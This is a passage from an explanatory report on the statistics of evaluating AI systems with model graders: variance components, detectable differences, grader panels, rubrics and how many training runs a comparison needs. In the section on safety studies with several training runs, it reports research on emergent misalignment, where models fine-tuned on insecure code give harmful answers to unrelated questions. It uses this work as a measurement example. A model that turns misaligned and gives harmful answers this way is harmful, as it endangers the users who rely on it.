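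The subtraction matters with other methods too. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance of systems' estimated abilities overstates the variance of their true abilities by the average squared standard error, because estimation error adds to the spread. Standard software for mixed models, which are regressions that estimate variance components, makes the correction automatically and can handle missing verdicts.

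**Why one run is not enough.** A single run can't tell a grader's stable objection to one answer from chance, so the residual combines the highest interaction (system × item × grader) with random variation. With R repeats, the variance among repeated scores of the same answer measures the random variation, and

highest interaction = residual variance of the averaged scores − (variance among repeats) / R

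If the residual variance is 0.12 after averaging three repeats, and the variance among repeats is 0.06, then the repeats contribute 0.06 / 3 = 0.02 and the interaction contributes the other 0.10. Anand graded every answer three times to separate these two sources. Further repeats would reduce the 0.02 but not the 0.10.

Likewise, if each system answers each question only once, the system × item component includes luck in that one answer.

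### Measuring answers or measuring systems

The components don't determine a reliability until the team decides what it is measuring. Suppose a pilot gives these components:

| System | Item | Grader | System × item | System × grader | Item × grader | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If the task is to find the worst individual answers, all real differences between answers count as signal, which gives 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85. With one grader, the error that can change the order of the answers is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.10. Reliability is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10), or 0.89.

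If the task is to rank systems by their average over ten items, only the system component of 0.05 is signal. The differences in item difficulty cancel, and the error is 0.20/10 + 0.02 + 0.03/10, or 0.043. Reliability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.043), or 0.54, so the grader is poor at ranking systems even though it is good at sorting answers in the same data.

Differences between systems can also account for little of the variance in scores on real benchmarks. They made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of it in the scores that Anand collected on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2, another set of open-ended questions. Anand criticises earlier uses of generalizability theory on model graders for treating the item as the thing measured, because this shows how well graders label answers, not how well a benchmark separates systems.

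### Fixed and sampled facets

The team also has to decide how broadly its claim should apply. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set, or if researchers want to generalize beyond them. It is fixed if the study includes every possible condition, or if researchers don't need to generalize. "Sampled" is clearer than "random" here, because a facet can be random in this sense even if the grader involves no chance.

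Brennan gives an example in which two investigators use the same essay data, with each person's score averaged over three questions and two raters. One investigator wants the results to hold for other essay questions, and gets a reliability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. The other will always use the same three questions, so the person × question variance of 0.05 moves from error to signal, and reliability becomes 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or 0.88. However, the second investigator can't draw conclusions about how people would do on other questions. An analysis must treat at least one facet as sampled, because fixing them all would make the error zero by definition.

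*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, used seven AI raters and two human ones, and assumes that they represent a larger population. That is hard to verify for language models, because nobody draws them at random from all possible graders. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats the grader as fixed, because evaluators usually choose one on purpose, and treats the items and prompt wordings as samples.

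In a comparison of X and Y, the items and the grader are both fixed if the claim is "Y passes more of these 100 questions according to this grader". The broader claim "Y is better at questions of this kind" needs a wider margin of error, because the items and the grader are then only samples of those that could have been used.

**One benchmark or all questions like it.** The US standards agency NIST applied this distinction to benchmark questions in its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). The report separates benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

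Suppose a model always answers the same 70 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 30 wrong. Running the test again would change nothing, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, because another 100 questions could have been easier or harder. If the model instead had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, both accuracies would have a standard error of 4.6 points after one run.

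NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two real tasks that resemble these cases. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied more from question to question but were more consistent when a question was repeated. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

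NIST also fitted a mixed model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data.

### Where the error lay in a safety test

Messing ran a crossed study on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models answered 36 requests from 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. After three exclusions, 141 items remained, each a request with one model's answer. Three graders decided whether each answer was safe. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average safety score.

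| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × grader | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording × grader | 12.4% |
| Repeats | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the grader add up to 73%. Prompt wording alone contributed almost nothing, but its interaction with the grader contributed 12.4%. Rewording the prompt therefore moved the graders' scores in different directions, an effect that would have been hidden by averaging across all three graders.

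**Repeats still matter for a single item.** The repeat component contributes little error in Messing's full design because averaging almost eliminates it. The design has 141 items, five wordings, three graders and eight repeats, or 16,920 verdicts, so averaging divides the repeat component by 16,920 but the grader component by only 3. A single verdict isn't averaged, and Messing describes the repeat component as large at that level.

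The variance also differed by topic, from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. With verdicts coded as 0 or 1, the chance that two runs disagree is twice this variance, or about 0.2% for specialised advice and 6.6% for sex crimes. A team that uses a grader to block individual answers about sex crimes would have good reason to repeat the grading, even though repeats would barely change the benchmark's average.

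The 43.8% measures how much the graders differ in average strictness. This difference matters for a claim such as "94% of answers are safe", but it cancels out when comparing systems scored by the same grader. The system × grader interaction could change the order of the four models, but Messing didn't estimate it separately, so it is included in the item × grader share.

Three graders are also very few for estimating how much graders in general differ. If graders' averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three values runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. Messing dropped each grader in turn and found that the grader-related share stayed between 68% and 83%. No single grader therefore explains the result in this panel, but this check can't show whether the result would hold for other graders.

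Other tests have different main sources of error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no grader, differences between items within a subject category made up 72.2% of the variance of the average, and prompt wording only 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. A pilot's results therefore depend on the conditions it includes, and one faulty prompt can account for most of the variance.

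### When a coefficient describes the answers

Some reliability coefficients need only one run and no human labels, which makes them tempting. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested one called KR-20, which psychologists use for tests made up of yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / V_total)

K is the number of items on the checklist, p is the share of answers that satisfy a given item, and V_total is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others.

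Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu chose which claims to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each claim was present. It returned readable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

KR-20 was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would also have scored 0.52, so the value doesn't measure the grader's reliability. It was low because the answers contained a nearly random mix of claims, so whether an answer satisfied one item did little to predict whether it satisfied the others.

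The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the grader's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.073 to +0.074, so Zhu doesn't conclude that grading errors leave KR-20 unchanged. One grader with one prompt provides no variation between graders or wordings, so KR-20 can't separate the grader's errors from the differences between answers and between checklist items.

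Simulations show how much the set of answers matters. Zhu drew each answer's expected share of included claims from a range and varied the width of that range, called the spread. At a spread of 0.8, for example, the expected share ran from 10% to 90%.

| Spread of the answers | KR-20, no grading errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
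| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

This is called range restriction. Reliability falls when the things measured differ little, as it did for the kitchen scale with bags of flour. A grader that makes more errors can even have the same reliability as one that makes fewer, if the things it grades differ more. KR-20 was about 0.45 both with 10% errors at a spread of 0.6 and with 20% errors at a spread of 0.8.

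Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels as well, to see what a perfect grader would get. The labels also show that the grader was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The study used one grader on an artificial task, so these error rates are a poor guide to other uses, but the argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on them.

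### Item response theory and the 0.7 threshold

Without correct labels, a team can still learn about a grader by varying its prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does this with a model from educational testing, where item response theory estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions together. Here the answers take the place of students, and versions of the grading prompt take the place of exam questions. The probability that an answer scores at least k is

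P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

θ is the answer's estimated quality, which is the same for all versions of the prompt. Each version has its own thresholds b_k and its own a, which sets how sharply scores separate good answers from bad ones. An answer exactly at a threshold has a 50% chance of reaching that score. One unit above it, the chance is 88% if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5.

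Choi and colleagues compared the original prompt with versions that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They report prompt inconsistency and marginal reliability for each of seven graders. Prompt inconsistency measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score changes between versions of the prompt, and should be below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average estimation uncertainty, and should be at least 0.7.

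Measuring marginal reliability and prompt inconsistency separately can distinguish problems that a single coefficient would combine. When grading the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same marginal reliability (0.90 and 0.89), but prompt inconsistency was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. More detailed instructions tended to reduce inconsistency, while changing the rating scale had more effect on reliability.

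Choi and colleagues also treat a reliability under 0.7 as evidence that the language model is unfit to grade. Zhu objects that reliability depends on how much the graded answers differ. Estimating θ doesn't avoid this, because the statistical model assumes a standard spread of quality in every data set. If the answers are nearly alike, the scores appear to separate them less sharply, and reliability falls.

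The paper's results support Zhu on this point. All seven graders scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged whether chatbot replies were understandable, a yes-or-no question. The task or the scale is more likely to explain these low scores than a lack of ability in all seven models. GPT-4o's reliability for judging naturalness was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

A marginal reliability above 0.7 doesn't show that a grader's scores are valid. Graders of generated images had some of the highest marginal reliabilities in the study, from 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores had correlations close to zero with human ratings. θ comes from the grader's own scores, so any misjudgment the grader makes consistently is counted as quality.

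Marginal reliability is still useful for comparing graders on the same answers and scale, because the spread of the answers is then the same for all of them. On one set of helpfulness ratings, it was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini, which is evidence of a real difference. A pass mark of 0.7 across different data sets has little justification.

Zhu proposes measuring the effect of wording directly with a crossed pilot, in which one grader scores the same 210 answers with each of three paraphrases of its instructions. The report would give the variance due to wording in score units next to any reliability coefficient, since that variance doesn't depend on the spread of the answers. But three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate. In 200 simulated pilots with a true wording variance of 0.175, the estimates averaged 0.177 with a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single pilot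 could easily miss the effect or overestimate it twofold.

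## Deciding how many items, graders and seeds

A team can use the variance components from a pilot to predict the error of a larger evaluation before paying for it. Generalizability theory calls this a decision study. It shows whether to use additional grading calls on new items, more graders or repeats, and sometimes shows that no number of extra items will reduce the error enough.

### From variance components to a detectable difference

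Suppose all systems answer the same items and the same graders score every answer. The error variance of one system's average score is then

error variance = s_si/n_i + s_sj/n_j + s_sij/(n_i n_j) + s_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

Each s is a variance component: s_si for system × item, s_sj for system × grader (the j stands for "judge"), s_sij for the interaction of all three, and s_e for random variation between repeats. There are n_i items and n_j graders, and each grader scores each answer n_r times. The item and grader components cancel in a comparison, so they are not in the formula.

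The formula divides each component by the number of independent draws of it in the average. Random error is new on every call, so adding items, graders or seeds reduces the contribution of s_e. A grader's bias toward Y's style shifts its grades in the same direction on every item, so only adding graders reduces the contribution of s_sj.

The gap between two systems contains the errors of both, which doubles the variance. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest observed gap that reaches significance at the 5% level:

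minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Suppose a pilot on a five-point scale gives s_sj = 0.05 and 0.3 for each of the other three components. With 30 items, one grader and one score per answer, the error variance is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.08. The minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.08), or 0.78 points. Tripling the number of items, graders or scores per answer would each raise the number of calls per system from 30 to 90, but they would lower the minimum detectable difference by very different amounts.

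| Design | Error variance | Minimum detectable difference | True gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, one grader, one score per answer | 0.080 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Three scores per answer | 0.073 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| 90 items | 0.060 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Three graders | 0.033 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Repeats hardly help because random variation contributes only 0.01 of the 0.08. The system × grader component contributes 0.05, and only the last design reduces it.

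### Why 1.96 standard errors give only 50% power

The last column of the table matters more for planning. If the true gap between two systems is exactly at the threshold of 0.78 points, the measured gap will fall below it about half the time, and the team will miss a real difference. Power, the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, is then only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

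Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. If the true gap is one standard error, the power is 17%, and any significant estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors, about twice the true gap. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that underpowered experiments were common in language research, and concluded that the most typical design for studies with human raters had too little power to detect small differences between models.

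For pass or fail verdicts from a single grader, the paired results are enough to estimate power. In the running example, only Y passes on 16 of the 100 questions and only X passes on 8. The standard error of the eight-point gap is

√((0.24 − 0.08²) / 100) = 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points. Y's lead is not significant. To detect a true gap of eight points with 80% power, the team would need about 290 questions. A true gap of four points would take about 1,170, if the systems disagreed on the same share of questions.

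Treating the two pass rates as independent would have given a standard error of 6.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing increases precision without adding questions. Miller also warns that grouped questions don't count as independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, which is the precision expected from about a ninth as many independent questions.

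If new questions are hard to find, the systems can answer the existing ones several times. Averaging these answers reduces the random variation in each question's score, but not the variation due to the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

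### The ceiling on a single grader

With one grader, adding items shrinks every term of the error formula except s_sj. Reliability, which is s_s / (s_s + error variance) with s_s as the system variance, therefore approaches a limit:

single-grader ceiling = s_s / (s_s + s_sj)

If s_s is 0.2 in the example above, the ceiling for one grader is 0.2/0.25, or 0.80. One grader reaches a reliability of 0.71 with 30 items and 0.79 with 300, while three graders reach 0.86 with 30 items. The number of items a single grader needs rises steeply near the ceiling, from 54 for a reliability of 0.75 to 141 for 0.78 and 285 for 0.79, and no number of items is enough to reach 0.80. The minimum detectable difference with one grader also cannot fall below 1.96 × √0.1, or 0.62 points, however many items the team adds.

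The ceiling applies only when the grader is a sampled facet. If the claim is limited to one fixed grader, the s_sj term drops out of the error, and the minimum detectable difference with 30 items falls from 0.78 to 0.48. With 90 items it falls to 0.28, so adding items does help for this narrower claim.

### How fine a difference real benchmarks can detect

Anand measured these quantities with about 350,000 grading calls. The main panel of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) answered 42 items from MT-Bench, 32 from AlpacaEval 2 and 17 from Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts. A slightly different panel answered a fourth set of 30 items, which Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. Nine graders scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

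Six of the nine graders were current models, three from each of two companies. The others were an outdated model, a deliberately weak one, and a copy of one of the six reached through a different provider. Anand treats the results for the six current models as the main result, because nobody would choose the other three as graders, and reports the results for all nine as a check.

| Items | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8, from all nine | Graders needed for 0.8, from the six |
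|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of graders needed assume 30 items and three scores per answer. With all nine graders, every ceiling is below the conventional threshold of 0.8. With only the six current graders, MT-Bench's ceiling is the only one below 0.8, and its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be above or below 0.8. A published reliability figure therefore means little without a list of the graders it covers.

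The ceiling also depends on what counts as a system. When Anand treated the 14 models as the systems, instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt, MT-Bench's ceiling with nine graders fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The minimum detectable difference is a better number to plan with because its formula doesn't contain s_s, which avoids much of this problem. Anand could estimate it to within about 7%, whereas the uncertainty in s_s was larger than s_s itself.

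With 30 items, one of the nine graders and one score per answer, the minimum detectable difference was 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on the selected items. The figure for the selected items is high partly because systems' average scores were more spread out on those items. Relative to the spread on each set, MT-Bench was the least precise of the four.

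Anand also collected improvements that papers had reported on pointwise scales and converted 60 of them to the same five-point range. Seventeen of these were on MT-Bench, with a median gain of 0.17 points. All 17 were smaller than the minimum detectable difference, which was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with MT-Bench's full 80.

Anand cautions that seventeen is a small number and that the generic rubric behind these figures was less precise than MT-Bench's own grading instructions. Between 60% and 73% of all 60 gains fell below the measured floors, depending on the floor used, but most of those gains came from benchmarks that Anand had not tested. The paper therefore presents that share as an upper limit.

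The minimum detectable difference of 0.54 comes from the panel that includes the weak and outdated graders, and the paper doesn't give the figure for the six current ones. If only the system × grader component differed between the panels, MT-Bench's higher ceiling would imply about 0.39 with 80 items. For a claim about one fixed grader, the published components imply about 0.25. The median gain of 0.17 is below both, but some of the 17 gains may exceed one or both.

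The formula also treats the two systems as unrelated draws from the panel. Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a grader that scores one highly for its style will often do the same for the other. This shared effect cancels in the difference between their scores, so such comparisons can be more precise than the formula predicts. The typical MT-Bench gain still looks too small to establish from one evaluation, though "all 17" holds only for the broadest claim and the widest panel.

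More precision doesn't guarantee more validity. On SummEval, Anand went from 10 items and one grader to 50 items and nine graders. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with three human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Spending a fixed number of calls

If every grading call costs the same, repeats are never the best purchase for a comparison of averages. The last term of the error formula is s_e divided by the total number of calls per system, so it stays the same however the team splits those calls. Using them for new items or graders instead of repeats also reduces the other terms. With one score per answer, the error is smallest when

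n_i / n_j = s_si / s_sj

In the worked example, the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or six items per grader. For 90 calls, that means about 23 items and four graders, with a minimum detectable difference of 0.50 points. Thirty items and three graders give 0.51, so the split only needs to be roughly right.

Anand's best designs for MT-Bench follow the same pattern. They use 30 items and four graders for a budget of 120 calls, 60 items and six graders for 360, and 108 items and ten graders for 1,080. At every budget, it was best to have each grader score each answer only once.

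Calls don't all cost the same. A new item needs a new answer from every system, which can cost far more than the grading if each answer is an agent's two-hour attempt at a task. A new grader may cost ten times as much as the old one, and the team has to check it against human labels. Copies of one model don't count as separate graders. Running the same model through two providers produced at most 5% of the disagreement that Anand found between different current models.

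Messing did a similar calculation for the AILuminate safety benchmark that also included prices, and projected the standard error of the average safety score for 360 possible designs. The starting point was 141 items with one grader, one prompt wording and no repeats.

| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one grader, no repeats | 1× | Starting point |
| Three wordings, three graders, no repeats | 9× | 49% lower |
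| Five wordings, three graders, eight repeats | 120× | Only about 5% lower still |

Most of the money in the largest design goes to repeats. Within the original budget, a team could still lower the standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more graders. Beyond about 1,000 calls, extra spending did little to reduce the standard error.

These projections are uncertain because they are based on a pilot. But choosing the best change is easier than predicting the exact error. In Messing's simulations, the pilot identified the most useful change every time under the default assumptions.

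### When more data makes an interval less trustworthy

A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of items can become less trustworthy as the evaluation grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, which three graders each scored with five prompt wordings. The quantity to estimate was the average result over all 15 combinations of grader and wording. Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one combination at a time, as a team with a single grader and prompt would.

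These intervals contained the target about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around the result for one grader and one wording, which differs a little from the average of all 15. For a share near 39%, like the target here, the margin of error from sampling alone is about ten percentage points with 100 matches and two with 2,000. A grader that is off by two points therefore has little effect on how often the interval contains the target with 100 matches, but makes it miss far more often with 2,000.

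Messing's wider intervals, which add the variance from graders and wordings, contained the target at least 95% of the time at every size. They were somewhat wider than this target required because they also allow for graders and wordings outside the 15 combinations. Anand also found that resampling only the items understated the margin of error, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 on the four item sets.

Intervals based only on repeated runs of the same tasks are often narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work in a command line, publishes such intervals, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

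### Training runs are a separate sample

Everything so far treats X and Y as finished systems. If the claim is that Y's training method beats X's, each trained model is one observation of its method, no matter how many of its answers a grader has scored. With m training runs per method, the variance of the gap between the two averages is

variance of the gap = 2 × (V_train + V_score) / m

V_train is the variance between the true scores of models that the same method produces, and V_score is the error variance of each model's measured score. Grading more answers reduces only V_score.

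Suppose the true scores of models trained with the same method have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 1 point. With three models per method, the difference between two methods' average scores has a standard error of 2.58 points. Grading ten times as many answers from each model lowers it to 2.46. Training three more models per method instead lowers it to 1.83. Neither change removes a grader's bias toward a style that one of the methods always produces, so the study may also need more than one grader.

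The next table gives the smallest true effect that a two-sided t-test at the 5% level detects with 80% power. The unit in the middle column is the standard deviation of measured scores across runs with the same method.

| Training runs per method | Detectable effect, in standard deviations | If the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 11.3 points |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 points |
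| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.8 points |

With few runs, the averages are less precise, and the standard deviation is estimated from few values, so the t-test requires a larger difference relative to the standard error. With three runs per method, the threshold for significance is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes about 17 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100.

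Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by trial and error, faced this problem years before model graders existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained an agent ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves looked like the results of two different methods, and a t-test found the difference statistically significant.

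Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) similarly found, in *How Many Random Seeds?*, that two sets of five runs of the same algorithm differed significantly (p = 0.031). In a second comparison, between two variants that did differ, a one-sided test with five runs each had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one in the pilot. Ten runs each lowered that chance to 19%.

Colas and colleagues also warn against planning from a small pilot, because five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation. In one of their examples, a plausible underestimate leads a team to choose seven runs per algorithm when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. Few teams that train large language models can afford that many, but they can instead pool variance estimates from earlier experiments with the same training setup.

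Changing only the seed between runs may not average out enough of the chance variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of chance at a time on five tasks with image, text and biological data. The choice of data caused the most variation, and the random starting weights usually caused less than half as much. Runs that use the same data split and tuned settings are correlated, and averaging them can't remove the error they share, just as adding items can't remove one grader's preferences. Even on the task where the method worked best, repeated runs that changed only the starting weights never gave a more precise estimate than two fully independent runs.

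Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated the common practice of comparing one run of each method. This led to false positives in about 10% of cases where the methods did not differ, and it missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter. They recommend varying as many arbitrary choices as possible between runs, including the order and selection of the data.

### Safety studies with several training runs

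Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, nearly all with two seeds. Each trained model completed 240 prompts three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training, so a positive number means insecure code did more harm.

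| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

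Schreiber and Goldstein count the first two models as consistently misaligned. They count the next three as inconsistent because each had a significant result with only one seed. A team that trained Llama-3.1-70B once could have reported either a clear effect or none, depending on the seed. The last model is more troubling because its difference changed sign between seeds, and the second result was significant in the unexpected direction.

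More grading would not have settled these cases, because 94% of the scores were identical when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored answers again. The p-values describe the answers of particular trained models and don't measure how much another training run would differ. With the training run as the unit of analysis, each model has only two differences. Even for DeepSeek-V3.1, a t-test on its two differences, +3.06 and +4.42, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

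"Inconsistent" may also be too harsh a label for the middle three models. Their differences were positive with both seeds, and 0.049 and 0.051 are nearly equal even though they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Two runs are too few to distinguish an effect that appears only sometimes from one that is always present but varies in size.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, used more runs. It trained two small models on each of two harmless data sets, with five seeds per combination. A model grader then judged which of 440 unsafe requests each trained model had fulfilled. The largest spread between seeds, from 0.73 to 0.82, suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. With that deviation, five runs per method could detect a difference of about 0.08 between two training methods. The main finding is much less sensitive to the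 choice of seed, because every combination became substantially more harmful than the model it started from. But the effect of temperature on the Llama models was small compared with the spread between seeds, so a researcher with only one trained model might have reached a different conclusion about it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a way of preventing emergent misalignment and correctly treated the training run as the unit of analysis. It graded 100 answers to each of eight questions, reduced them to one misalignment rate per trained model, and drew error bars across three training runs per setting. Three runs can detect only very large effects. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Three runs per setting would be enough to detect this 17-point drop if the standard deviation between runs was below about 5.5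 points.

When retraining is too expensive, some teams generate new answers from the same trained model. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, did this five times on 50 prompts and found that win rates varied by only a few points. Its developers acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining with several seeds. The result supports a claim about the model they trained, but doesn't show how the method would perform if training were repeated.

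### How many for each kind of claim

**One item's verdict.** Repeats are most worthwhile for deciding a single item, such as whether a particular transcript shows cheating, because grading other items can't help. Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 repeats matched the grader's long-run verdict 95% of the time on average, and that unstable items needed 15 or more. The number needed depends on how evenly the grader's verdicts split. If a grader prefers A 80% of the time, the majority of 11 repeats will be A in 99% of tests, but if it prefers A 60% of the time, the majority will be A in only 75%. A near-even split is a reason to send the item to a person. So is the risk of serious harm from an error, because a majority vote only recovers the grader's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

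**A system's average score.** A claim such as "this system averages 4.2" needs the item and grader components as well, because nothing cancels them. The error variance gains three terms, for item, grader and item × grader:

extra error = s_i/n_i + s_j/n_j + s_ij/(n_i n_j)

With the variance components from the pilot that compared sorting answers with ranking systems, 30 items and one grader give a margin of error of 0.62 points. Increasing the number of items to 300 lowers the margin only to 0.53, because the error from the single grader's strictness remains. The team should either add graders or limit its claim to the score that a named grader gives.

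A comparison of two systems should use the same items and graders for both and score each answer once. It needs enough items and graders that 2.8 × √(2 × error variance) is no larger than the smallest gap worth detecting. If s_sj alone makes that impossible with one grader, the comparison needs more graders before it needs more items. For a claim about one fixed grader, the paired standard error is enough, and the rest of the budget should go to items.

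To measure the effect of a training method, a team should first choose the number of training runs, using the standard deviation between earlier runs, and then grade only enough answers to make V_score small compared with V_train. Five runs per method are suitable for detecting an effect of two of these standard deviations, and ten for an effect of 1.3. A team that can do only one run of each method can still compare the two resulting models, but should present the result as a difference between those models.

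## Lowering the error: rubric, format, repeated votes and panels

A team that finds too much error in its grading can rewrite the rubric, ask for choices instead of scores, take a vote over repeated gradings, or use a panel of graders. These remedies address different errors, and voting cannot remove a mistake that all the votes share.

### A better rubric can replace many graders

Anand's main study graded every benchmark with one generic rubric on a 0-to-5 scale. A second experiment graded MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. The table compares the two on the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight graders.

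| | Generic rubric | MT-Bench's own |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance that comes from systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Single-grader ceiling | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items | 18 | 3 |
| Minimum detectable difference with one grader, on a five-point range | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The last row hardly changes, which shows that the gain came mostly from a wider spread between the same systems' scores. The graders still disagreed by nearly as many points as before. The published figures imply that the variance between systems doubled, from about 0.045 to 0.089, while the system × grader component fell only from about 0.027 to 0.022.

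The matching matters because the two experiments lost different data. One low-cost grader returned so many empty replies to the longer MT-Bench prompts that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 items. Before matching, the experiments needed 25 and 3 graders, so the lost data explain little of the difference.

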